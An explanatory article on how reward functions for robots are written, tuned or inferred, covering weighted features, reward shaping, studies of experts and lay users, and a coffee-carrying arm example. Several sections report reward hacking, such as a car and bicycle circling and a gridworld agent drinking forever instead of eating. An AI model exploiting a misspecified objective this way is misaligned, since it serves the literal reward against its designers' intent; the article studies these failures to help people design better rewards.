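# Writing, Tuning or Learning a Robot's Reward Function: Why Users Rarely Write One Directly

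## Reward functions, features and the people who set them

A reward function defines good behaviour for a robot by giving a number to each step of what it does. A robot that plans its movements, or learns them by practice, looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers mostly write the function by hand, through trial and error, as a post from the Stanford AI Lab describes. The people who later share a kitchen or a hospital ward with the robot seldom see the function. They are given a menu of settings or asked to show the robot what they want, in which case software works out a reward from what they did.

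### States, actions and returns

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, divides time into steps. At each step the robot has a description of its situation, the *state*, and uses it to pick an *action*. One step later it receives a reward and is in a new state. For an arm that moves objects from one place to another, the state might be the latest joint angles and velocities, and the action the voltage sent to each motor. The reward might be +1 for every object the arm puts in place, with a small deduction at each step for jerky motion.

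A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete course of behaviour. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if an arm's state includes its joint angles but not the position of the laptop on the table, a reward computed from that state cannot penalise passing over the laptop.

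The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. The robot maximises the return, or its average where chance plays a part, so a step with a poor reward can be the right one if it leads to higher rewards later. People apparently find this hard to keep in mind. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that even experts tend to judge each pairing of state and action by itself.

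Often later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, does this:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward is multiplied by about 0.39, and a robot that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of infinity. Discounting also changes which behaviour is best. In one of the textbook's exercises, a robot earns +1 for escaping a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discount. Escaping after ten steps has the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favour speed. Either a discount or a reward of −1 for every step in the maze would fix this.

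Many roboticists minimize a *cost* instead of maximizing a reward. Knox points out in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that the two differ only by a minus sign. Knox also treats a reward function as a ranking, because it gives every trajectory a return and so orders them from best to worst. Doubling every reward keeps that order. Adding the same bonus to every step may change it, because when some trajectories take longer than others, the bonus rewards the robot for taking more time.

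### Features and weights

Nobody writes down a separate number for every possible state of a robot arm. The practical course is to pick a few measured properties of behaviour, called *features*, and to say how much each one counts. The second set of numbers are the *weights*. In the simplest and commonest form the reward is a weighted sum:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here φ is the list of feature values and w the list of weights. A positive weight makes the robot seek more of a feature, a negative weight makes it seek less, and a weight of zero makes the feature irrelevant. Because the weights stay the same from step to step, one can total each feature over the trajectory and then apply the weights once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a simulated arm that carries a cup of coffee. The four features are the cup's distance from a laptop,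 its height above the table, its distance from a person and how upright it stays.

Driving rewards can take the same form. One on Knox's slides, from the makers of the CARLA driving simulator, is a weighted sum of five changes between one moment and the next. Among these, progress along the route has a weight of 1, an increase in speed (in km/h) has a weight of 0.05, and an increase in the car's overlap with the sidewalk has a weight of −2.

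A neural network could represent a far wider range of rewards than a weighted sum. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) still uses a weighted sum because it fits directly into the software that computes a robot's motion and because a person can read it. Readability matters especially when that person is not an engineer, since they can argue about a weight of −2 on the sidewalk but hardly about an individual parameter of a neural network.

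The form is also less rigid than the word "linear" suggests, because a feature can be any calculation. In a robot arm task in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), the features for closeness to the table and to the person are smooth functions of distance, and one version measures distance to a line along the person's body or arm instead of to a single point. But whoever picks the features limits what the weights can express. If no feature measures the tilt of the cup, no setting of the weights can reward keeping it level.

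### Three paths for a cup of coffee

An invented example, with round numbers, makes this concrete. An arm has to carry coffee across a table where a laptop lies open and a person is sitting. It can take one of three paths. Path A is the most direct, at 1.0 m, and holds the cup over the laptop for 2 seconds. Path B is 1.4 m long and goes round the laptop, but spends 1 second close to the person. Path C keeps clear of both and is 2.0 m long. The arm takes whichever path has the lowest cost, with no discounting:

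cost = length in metres + c × seconds over the laptop + p × seconds close to the person

Written as a reward, this is w·φ with weights −1, −c and −p. The weight on length can be fixed at −1 because only the ratios between the weights matter. This makes c and p exchange rates against length. If c is 0.6, the arm will travel up to 0.6 m further to save one second over the laptop. In a second room, furniture lengthens path C to 4.0 m and everything else is the same.

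| Path | Length | Over laptop | Close to person | Cost if c = 0.1, p = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.5, p = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.6, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 2 s | 0 s | **1.2** | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.4 m | 0 s | 1 s | 1.5 | **1.5** | 2.1 |
| C, first room | 2.0 m | 0 s | 0 s | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |
| C, second room | 4.0 m | 0 s | 0 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Bold type marks the lowest-cost path in the first room. With both weights at 0.1, the laptop and the person barely affect the cost, and the arm takes the short path A. Raising c to 0.5 increases the cost of A from 1.2 to 2.0 and leaves B at 1.5, so the arm takes B, which goes by the person. With c = 0.6 and p = 0.7, it takes C by a narrow margin.

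With those last weights, the arm passes close to the person again in the second room, because C's total penalty there is 4.0 and B's is still 2.1. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the person meant. It suits someone who would accept a second of closeness to spare the arm an extra 2.6 m, but not someone who meant "keep away from me". That person could not have discovered the problem in the first room, where any c above 0.5 combined with any p above 0.6 produces path C. To keep the arm on C in the second room, c has to be above 1.5 and p above 2.6.

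Professional reward designers constantly run into this problem. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes rounds of tuning in which a change to the reward corrects the robot's behavior in one environment but breaks it in another.

### Who knows what

A *practitioner* builds or trains the robot. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) lists the skills this takes: programming, path planning, localisation, mapping, kinematics (the geometry of how joints move a limb), control theory, computer vision and machine learning. A *domain expert* knows the job the robot is there to do. The survey's examples include healthcare and factory workers, some with a technical education but most with little or no background in programming or robotics. An *end user* lives or works with the robot and doesn't need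 to know how it learns. The survey covers systems built for children, older adults, caregivers and shop workers, among others. One person can fill two of these roles. For example, a nurse who works beside a robot arm all day is both a domain expert and an end user.

In the coffee example, the practitioner knows whether the camera can find the laptop and what distance counts as "close" in the software. A care worker who serves hot drinks to frail patients knows how often cups spill and how bad a scald is. The person at the table knows whether the laptop is a cheap spare or holds the only copy of a thesis, and whether an arm passing at shoulder height makes them flinch. All of this is relevant to c and p, and none of the three people knows all of it.

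Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) observed in *Power to the People* that skilled practitioners usually do the work of applied machine learning, while the future users, who are often the domain experts, have limited involvement.

Those users may not have the numbers ready. According to Ratner and colleagues, even the designer knows the true reward only implicitly and has to turn an intuition into a numerical description. An intuition about the task is also not enough, because people choose a reward based partly on their beliefs about the robot, which may be wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) includes this gap in its definition of a bad reward. A person picks a reward that would produce exactly the right behaviour if the robot and its surroundings were as that person believes. The reward is *misspecified* if, given what the robot can really do, some best policy under it violates one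 of the person's expectations. Somebody who believes that path C is always a short detour may be content with c = 0.6 and p = 0.7, and in the second room the fault lies in that belief rather than in their values.

### Four things a person can supply

The least demanding request is for a *behaviour setting*, such as a top speed or a zone the arm must keep out of. It acts on the behaviour directly, without changing the reward. Suppose the arm has a switch that forbids passing over the laptop. With c and p both at 0.1, the switch removes path A and the arm takes B, the same movement that c = 0.5 produced. The two instructions would produce different movements if B and C were each 10 m long. The arm with c = 0.5 would cross the laptop again, at a cost of 2.0, while the arm with the switch would travel the 10 m. At present, end users mostly get settings of this sort. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues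 write in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025) that end users can often customise a robot through simple interfaces, but that no robot yet lets them teach it as they would a pet or a junior colleague.

A person can also supply the *weights* for features that a practitioner has already chosen. Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to do this for a simulated robot crossing a coloured grid. The participants saw the route the robot ought to take and moved sliders to find a reward that would produce it. The coffee arm would have two sliders, c and p. The person has to decide how much one feature matters relative to another, which few people do about their own laptop, but does not have to remember to include the laptop as a feature.

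A person asked to write a *whole reward function* loses that help and must decide which things count as well as how much. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to assign numbers to pairs, each combining a fact about the situation with an action. The reward for taking an action in a given state is the sum of that action's numbers for the facts that hold there. This gives the person the most control, but also the most room to forget something. Someone writing the coffee reward from scratch might carefully choose numbers for the laptop and themselves and never think of the cat.

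The last option is to ask the user for no numbers, only for *evidence* from which software infers the reward. Baraka and colleagues list demonstrations, corrections, evaluations (a "good" or "bad" after the robot has acted) and rankings, and add that spoken or written language can convey any of these. The person at the table might guide the arm along path B by hand, or watch A and B on a screen and pick B. If that choice follows the cost formula, then 1.4 + p is less than 1.0 + 2c, which many pairs of weights satisfy. This method is convenient, but Rani and colleagues note that people have less control over how the system interprets such a signal than over a specification they wrote themselves.

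A robot's makers can use more than one of these methods. In the case study in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person first gives each of three features a weight of 0.55. The robot then shows a trajectory and asks the person to improve it. The improved version is more efficient but stays less close to the table, which shows that closeness to the table should not come at the expense of efficiency. The person then compares two trajectories to make fine adjustments.

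The four requests differ in who has to know what. A person setting a keep-out switch only needs an opinion on whether the robot should avoid laptops, but a practitioner must have foreseen that someone would want the switch. Someone setting weights must judge how much each feature matters relative to the others, and someone writing a whole reward function also needs a complete list of what matters. A person providing evidence must be able to perform good behaviour or recognise it, and the rest depends on a practitioner's assumptions about how people demonstrate and choose. A robot's makers therefore have to decide which of the four to ask of the practitioner, the domain expert and the person at the table.

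## How experts write a reward function, and where they go wrong

Unlike others who might set a robot's reward, practitioners can train the robot on a draft, watch what it does and change the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used this kind of trial and error for their most recent reward function. Knox has sketched a more careful procedure in a set of slides, but says there that no best practices exist yet. The steps in writing a reward function are still fairly standard, and experts can make mistakes at any of them.

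### From a measure of success to a set of weights

The designer begins with a *task metric*, the measure of success that ultimately matters. For a walking robot, this might be how closely it follows the commanded speed and direction, and for a lunar lander, whether it lands on the pad. Knox advises finding the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, then splitting each into per-step amounts that add up to the right total. Travel time is easy to split, since a reward of −1 per step, as in the maze, makes the return minus the time taken. With a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of winning. A designer can check rewards like these by asking whether they want more of what the return measures.

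Experts next choose the features. For the walker, a standard simulated test task, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three: survival, forward movement and control effort. Rewards for real machines tend to be longer. *HORIZON* (2026) has one with 14 terms for a legged robot. It gives a weight of 1.25 each to matching the commanded speed and matching the commanded turning rate, −2.0 to bouncing up and down, −5.0 to holding the body at the wrong height, −0.02 to abrupt changes of action, and −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to joint acceleration. Nobody can tell from these weights alone what the reward emphasises, because the features come in different units. If the acceleration term takes a value of one million, it contributes −0.25, which is more than a modest error in body height would subtract.

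The designer also decides how often the reward gives the robot feedback. A *sparse* reward is zero except when the robot succeeds or fails, while a *dense* reward gives feedback at most steps. The 14-term reward is dense because the robot has a speed and a body height at every step.

Then the designer guesses a set of weights, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and watches it. If the robot drags its feet, the designer adds a term for lifting them or raises a weight, and trains again. The longer each training run takes, the fewer rounds the designer has time for. On the tiny grid Booth and colleagues used, one run with a neural network took between 3 and 11 minutes. A run for a humanoid robot used to take hours or days.

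### Sparse rewards and shaping

Sutton and Barto's textbook recommends a reward that restates the task metric, specifying what the robot should achieve but not how. Few practitioners follow this advice, because such rewards are usually sparse and robots learn badly from sparse rewards.

A robot that learns by practice starts out acting more or less at random. Suppose it has to make 15 correct moves in a row, choosing from four options each time. Random play succeeds about once in a billion attempts (4¹⁵ ≈ 1.07 billion). Until the robot succeeds, every attempt scores 0, so it can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. After a success, it still has to work out which moves were responsible, which is known as the *credit assignment problem*. Discounting weakens the signal further. Knox calculates that for a car that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99, a reward 69 seconds away counts for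 a thousandth of its full value.

Designers add rewards for intermediate behaviour, which is called *reward shaping*. Knox gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. A robot on a grid should reach a goal square as fast as possible, and the designer gives it +1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. If the goal is five moves away, going straight there earns 5. Stepping forward and back for 100 moves earns 50, and the robot can continue indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

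Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping without this defect. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is, and rewards the robot for changes in that number:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The state is s before the action and s′ after it. The original reward is r, and the robot learns from r′. On the grid, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With no discount, a step toward the goal adds 1 and a step away subtracts 1, so pacing back and forth adds nothing overall.

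The best policy stays the same because almost everything cancels when one adds up the shaping terms along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every trajectory from that start gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

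Individual steps can still seem to reward idleness. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stands still five squares from the goal receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 over an endless trajectory. A robot that walks straight to the goal and stays there also collects exactly 5 from the shaping, so any difference in their returns comes from the original reward.

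Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that this kind of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two behaviours only if both start from the same state or the same distribution of states. The designer also has to set Φ to zero wherever a trajectory can end, because otherwise a term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains when the trajectory ends after T steps. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes a proof that any other form of shaping may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

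*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary reward shaping with the potential-based form on a humanoid robot and reports that the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally. However, its terms were much less sensitive to the scale of their weights, which may be more useful than faster learning to someone who sets weights by trial and error.

Knox also recommends writing the reward for the task first and keeping any shaping hints in a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the original return stays flat, the robot is learning the hints and not the task. According to Knox, most projects have only one reward function, with the hints mixed in.

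### The car that drives in circles

The pacing robot and the circling bicycle are both cases of *reward hacking*, in which a robot earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Reward hacking can also happen without shaping. Stanford AI Lab describes a designer who rewards an autonomous car for maintaining a high speed. In a clip credited to Mat Kelcey, the car drives in circles. If each step earns the car's current speed, then circling at 10 m/s earns the same return as covering the route at 10 m/s, and the circling car has no junctions to slow down for. Speed was a good guide to quality among the behaviours the designer probably had in mind, such as dawdling or driving briskly along a road, but the search for a high return was not restricted to those behaviours.

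OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that also went round in circles instead of finishing. By 2020, DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of systems that met the literal terms of an objective without producing the intended result. An obvious fix for the car is to reward progress along the route instead of speed, which closes one loophole but may open another. Knox and co-workers audited published driving rewards and found that, under many of them, a drive that ends in a crash earns a higher reward than staying parked.

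### Thirty experts and a gridworld

Booth and colleagues tried to measure how often experts get a reward wrong, which we can't learn from anecdotes like these. They used a task small enough for a computer to work out the right answer.

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, which Booth and colleagues write in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. Written as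 a reward function, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1].

Before they involved any people, they trained agents on 5,196 of these rewards under different conditions and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed over the whole of training. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between the rankings for discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, τ was 0.07. Ties aside, the two rankings put a random pair of rewards in the same order about 53 or 54% of the time. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept agents fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps with γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

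A reward is *overfit* to a training set-up if it does well with that set-up and poorly across others. Overfitting explains only part of the disagreement between discount factors, because changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best as well as how the agent learns. The learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the agent's estimates, doesn't affect which behaviour is best, yet τ between learning rates was still only 0.11. Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that human experts had written. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, τ lay between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth pair, PPO and A2C, are related algorithms. Their τ was 0.25, and the best reward for both was the plain task metric. If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then use it to show that a rival algorithm does worse, readers may learn little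 about the algorithms from the comparison.

The 107 rewards came from the second part of the work, in which 30 people tried to solve the task. Each had an hour and was free to choose the reward, algorithm and settings. Each received $40, with a further $10 for the ten best agents. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the remaining 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

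When food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy under 83% of the submitted rewards was the correct one, but this fell to 47% when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% of participants had failed to encode the task they were trying to describe. Some may never have seen the layout where their reward failed, because the corners changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and only a third of the 12 possible layouts put food and water opposite each other. The result is still worrying, because someone who designs a reward for a real robot doesn't see every room in advance either.

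Nearly all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Half named a specific fault at least once before making a change. Others guessed. When choosing one of the four numbers, one participant said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all the rewards written by the 22 participants who had tried several and had submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They used standard versions of three algorithms. In 15 of the 22 cases (68%), a reward that the participant had discarded did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. For example, participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with one algorithm, DDQN. P20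 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept a DDQN agent fed for only about one step in every five episodes. With several discarded rewards and three algorithms, there were many chances for a discarded reward to beat the submitted one, so the 68% is better evidence that experts often throw away good rewards than an estimate of how many rewards are bad.

### Why participant P25's agent stays at the water

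Booth and colleagues traced the invalid rewards mainly to the experts' habit of judging each step by itself. Most participants (83%) scored how good each of the four states was to be in. Participant P25, for example, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. P25 thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. The resulting reward function, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], ranks the four states sensibly but makes the agent stand at the water and drink forever.

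Every episode lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from all four numbers lowers every undiscounted return by 60 and leaves the order of behaviours unchanged.

| State | Task metric | P25's reward | P25's reward minus 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Only hungry | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.65 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and on the adjusted scale it scores 0 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid, and the agent sets out. It has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty, and if it does, the walk also scores 0. It then eats for ten steps on average until thirst sets in, nine of them at 0.7 and the last at −0.65. Now it has to walk nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty, at −1.3 each.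 The round trip comes to

9 × 0.7 − 0.65 − 9 × 1.3 = −6.05

which is worse than staying put, and this is the lucky case. On the other 61% of trips the agent gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back without having eaten. The best policy under P25's reward is therefore to drink for the whole episode, and its score on the task metric is zero. Under the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], the walk back costs nothing, and every meal is a gain.

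If the food is three steps away, the walk back loses 3.9 instead of 11.7, and the lucky trip earns 1.75 more than staying, though the unlucky trips cancel most of that gain. The same arithmetic explains the reward of another participant, P23, which was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Compared with waiting at the water, being fed gains 0.5 per step and the thirsty walk loses 0.55 per step. Nine steps of eating make up for a walk of three steps but not for one of nine, which fits Booth and colleagues' finding that this reward was valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones. P23 even remarked that with a positive reward for being only hungry, the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

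P25 presumably meant the 0.3 to encourage the agent to drink, since it can't eat while thirsty. This would have worked if the 0.3 had been a potential. The agent would then have gained 0.3 when it quenched its thirst, lost 0.3 when the thirst returned, and gained nothing by staying at the water.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a little of this confusion can do serious damage. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a waiting state. From there it can pass through a stepping stone, where the reward is −1, to a large prize, after which it has to wait again. Suppose the prize is worth 20, the wait lasts 100 steps on average, and the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the prize. A full round now earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.2 per step. Standing on the stepping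 stone earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there and never collects the prize. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result. They prove that when the prize is large enough and the wait long enough, even a slight reward for the means leads to this outcome.

It is hard to say how far the 53% carries over to professional work. Hungry Thirsty is a single toy task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, though 17 of them were doing PhDs. They had an hour, while a robotics team may have months. In other ways the task was unusually easy. The participants did not have to choose features, so they could not forget one, and they knew the exact metric, which Booth and colleagues point out is often itself difficult to specify.

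### Later studies of practitioners

Two newer experiments test the skills involved separately. In the first, from 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested only whether practitioners can recognise a good reward function. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning looked at 12 trajectories of the Hungry Thirsty agent that a "domain expert" had ranked, and then chose between two reward functions. When they saw only the rewards and the ranked trajectories, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Extra time did not seem to help, as six participants spent longer in this condition than in the others and still chose worse. When they could also see a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The experimenters had deliberately included rewards that scored states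 one at a time, so the pairs were probably harder than average. But the rewards had only four numbers, and one participant still complained that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the result.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task whose standard weights differ greatly in scale. They received ready-made features and 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. After each change, they saw the return that their reward gave to every clip. Agents trained on the finished rewards reached the landing pad in 20% of trials, compared with 63% for participants who also saw a single score of agreement with the expert. The group without the score adjusted the weights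 50 times on average, and the group with it 44 times.

The groups had five and six members, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. One complete success and four complete failures would produce the reported mean of 20% and standard error of 20 points. The session was also too short to train an agent between adjustments, which most tools for reward design require, including those in which a language model drafts the reward. The experiment therefore measured how well practitioners reason about weights without watching a robot, and the low score suggests that they rely heavily on watching in ordinary work. It also suggests that trial and error is more than a bad habit, because practitioners don't appear to have a good substitute for it.

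### When writing the reward by hand works

Hand-written rewards work very well in some areas, and walking robots are the best current example. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, note that rewards for humanoids have traditionally had 20 or more terms, many of which prescribe how the robot should move. They added a term only when training needed it and ended with fewer than ten. The main terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Others keep the torso upright, guide the height of the swinging foot, stop the feet from crossing and discourage jerky control. With this reward, two kinds of humanoid robot learned in simulation to walk over rough ground and recover from pushes. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the policies also worked on the real robots.

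Nearly the same reward worked for both robots and three learning algorithms, so overfitting of the kind Booth and colleagues measured is not inevitable. A short reward probably helps, since each extra term is one more thing to tune to a particular set-up. Fast training also helps, because a designer who waits 15 minutes for a result can find and fix many more mistakes than one who waits until the next day. But the main reason the reward carried over is probably the task. A simulator gives the robot's exact speed, and "walk at the commanded speed without falling over" covers most of what anyone wants from a walking controller.

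Another of Knox's arguments for written rewards is that a robot learning from demonstrations or people's choices is limited by what people can show or recognise, whereas a well-specified reward can lead to performance far beyond that. A team can also read a written reward and trace a fault to a particular term. But the 2025 experiment shows that people who can read all four numbers of a reward may still not foresee how an agent will behave. It is easier to see what a reward leaves out. For example, a colleague of the speeding car's designer could have noticed that the reward did not include a destination.

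Experts' advantages shrink as success gets harder to measure. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in clinical decisions, because healthcare, unlike a game, has no natural score. They want researchers to benchmark reward functions and publish them as research contributions, which would at least give other experts, including clinicians, a chance to object. The designer of a robot that hands coffee to a frail patient has a similar problem. The designer can measure the time taken and the coffee spilled, but has no sensor for whether the patient felt rushed.

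## What happens when non-experts write a reward function

A patient knows when a robot makes them feel rushed, which its designer can't measure. One way to use that knowledge would be to let the patient write the reward function. Researchers have tended to assume that people without training can name a goal but will struggle to put numbers on behaviour. Rani and colleagues, who observe that the literature often treats the advantage of goals as self-evident, tested it in 2025 and found that their participants did at least as well with rewards as with goals.

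### Facts, actions and scores

In this experiment, a *goal* is a list of facts that should be true when the robot stops. Planning software looks for the shortest series of actions that makes them all true. A *reward* is a table of scores with one cell for each pair of a fact and an action.

There were three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot had to pick up a suitcase in a small workspace and drop it off somewhere else. The second involved stacking blocks on a table. In the third, a self-driving car had to collect a passenger, drop them off and keep itself charged. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, one of which was to exit the task. The score table had one cell for each pairing of a fact and an action, which made between 24 and 35 cells. In one example, the cell for exiting while holding the suitcase contains 50, so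 the robot earns 50 points for doing that.

Fifteen people from the recruitment platform Prolific took part in the main study. For each of the three tasks, they watched a video of a simple behaviour alongside the goal or the reward table that described it. They then saw a new behaviour and had to write a goal and a reward table that would produce it. This gave 45 goals and 45 reward tables.

To check a table, Rani and colleagues ran value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best action in every state under a given reward, and compared the resulting trajectory with the video. They checked goals against a fixed list of the right facts and allowed extra facts that were true at the end.

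### More correct rewards than correct goals

The participants got 21 of the 45 reward tables right (47%) and 8 of the 45 goals (18%). The goals were wrong mainly because people listed things that were true only partway through the task. Someone who had watched a robot pick up a suitcase, carry it and put it down might include "the robot is holding the suitcase", which is false by the end of the video, so no plan can satisfy the whole list. This matters less in a reward table, because a person can give some points for picking up the suitcase and more for delivering it, and the robot can earn both.

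The published figures on these errors are inconsistent. The results table labels all the wrong goals as incomplete lists, but according to the discussion, 75% of them contained incorrect facts and hardly any merely left one out. The discussion fits better with the follow-up, in which Rani and colleagues added animations to the videos to show when a fact became false, and five new participants got 73% of their goals right.

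A second follow-up used only the suitcase task and a simpler table, with one score for each fact and no actions. The gap between goals and rewards vanished in both follow-ups:

| Study | People | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards | Time per goal | Time per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% | 82 s | 149 s |
| Videos show facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% | 93 s | 167 s |
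| One score per fact, suitcase task only | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% | 84 s | 120 s |

With 15 specifications of each kind, the difference between 73% and 67% is a single specification. Rani and colleagues conclude from the second follow-up that the actions in the original table had helped people by letting them think step by step. This conclusion is hard to draw from the numbers, because the success rate for rewards rose when the actions were removed, and the task mix changed at the same time.

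Four of the 21 correct tables behind the 47% figure were underspecified. In each, the behaviour in the video was only one of several with the highest return, so the robot might have chosen another. Under the study's formal definition, even a table full of zeros is correct, because no behaviour then beats any other. Without those four tables the rate is 38%, still double the rate for goals. The 45 tables also came from only 15 people, so one person who misunderstood the form could account for three failures. Five of the 15 had taken a course in AI, and one described themselves as an expert.

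The study is therefore good evidence that lay people do not find rewards harder to get right than goals. It is weaker evidence that they write rewards well, since 53% of the tables were wrong in the main study and a third were wrong in each follow-up.

### Slower and less confident

Specifying rewards took people more effort than specifying goals. In the main study, participants spent an average of 149 seconds on a reward table and 82 seconds on a goal. They rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and 87% said goals were easier to specify. In a pilot where three people thought aloud, one said of the reward form, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this."

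However, participants in the main study judged their own performance poorly. They rated themselves 14.2 out of 20 for writing goals and 10.2 for writing rewards (higher appears to mean better), although their goals were wrong far more often. People who feel that they are bad at writing rewards may avoid it even when they are doing it correctly.

Reading a reward was easier than writing one. Another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward table and picked the behaviour it would produce from three videos. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, and took about as long over each, though most still said rewards were harder. Their task is hardly comparable to the one in Muslimani and colleagues' earlier experiment, where practitioners did much worse at choosing between two rewards unaided. Those practitioners had to predict which reward would train a better agent in a world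 with chance in it, and Rani and colleagues left chance out.

They also used tasks in which the robot could not get stuck in a loop, which ruled out the mistake made by participant P25, whose agent stood at the water and drank forever. Lay people do make this mistake when the task allows it. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes earlier work in which people used rewards to teach simple learners to cross a 3 × 3 grid while staying on a trail. The learners often found a cycle of moves with a positive total reward and repeated it without ever finishing. Those teachers were not filling in a table, but they made the same arithmetic error. A reward table that does acceptably well in tasks without loops could therefore fail badly when loops are possible.

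### What a goal cannot say about coffee

Even if people prefer goals and do about as well with them, rewards are still useful because a goal only describes how things should end. All three of the coffee arm's paths end with the cup in the same place, so "the cup is in front of the person" fits them equally well, and a planner that looks for the shortest solution will carry the coffee over the laptop. Rani and colleagues prove more generally that some behaviours, such as a deliberate detour, are best under some reward but under no goal.

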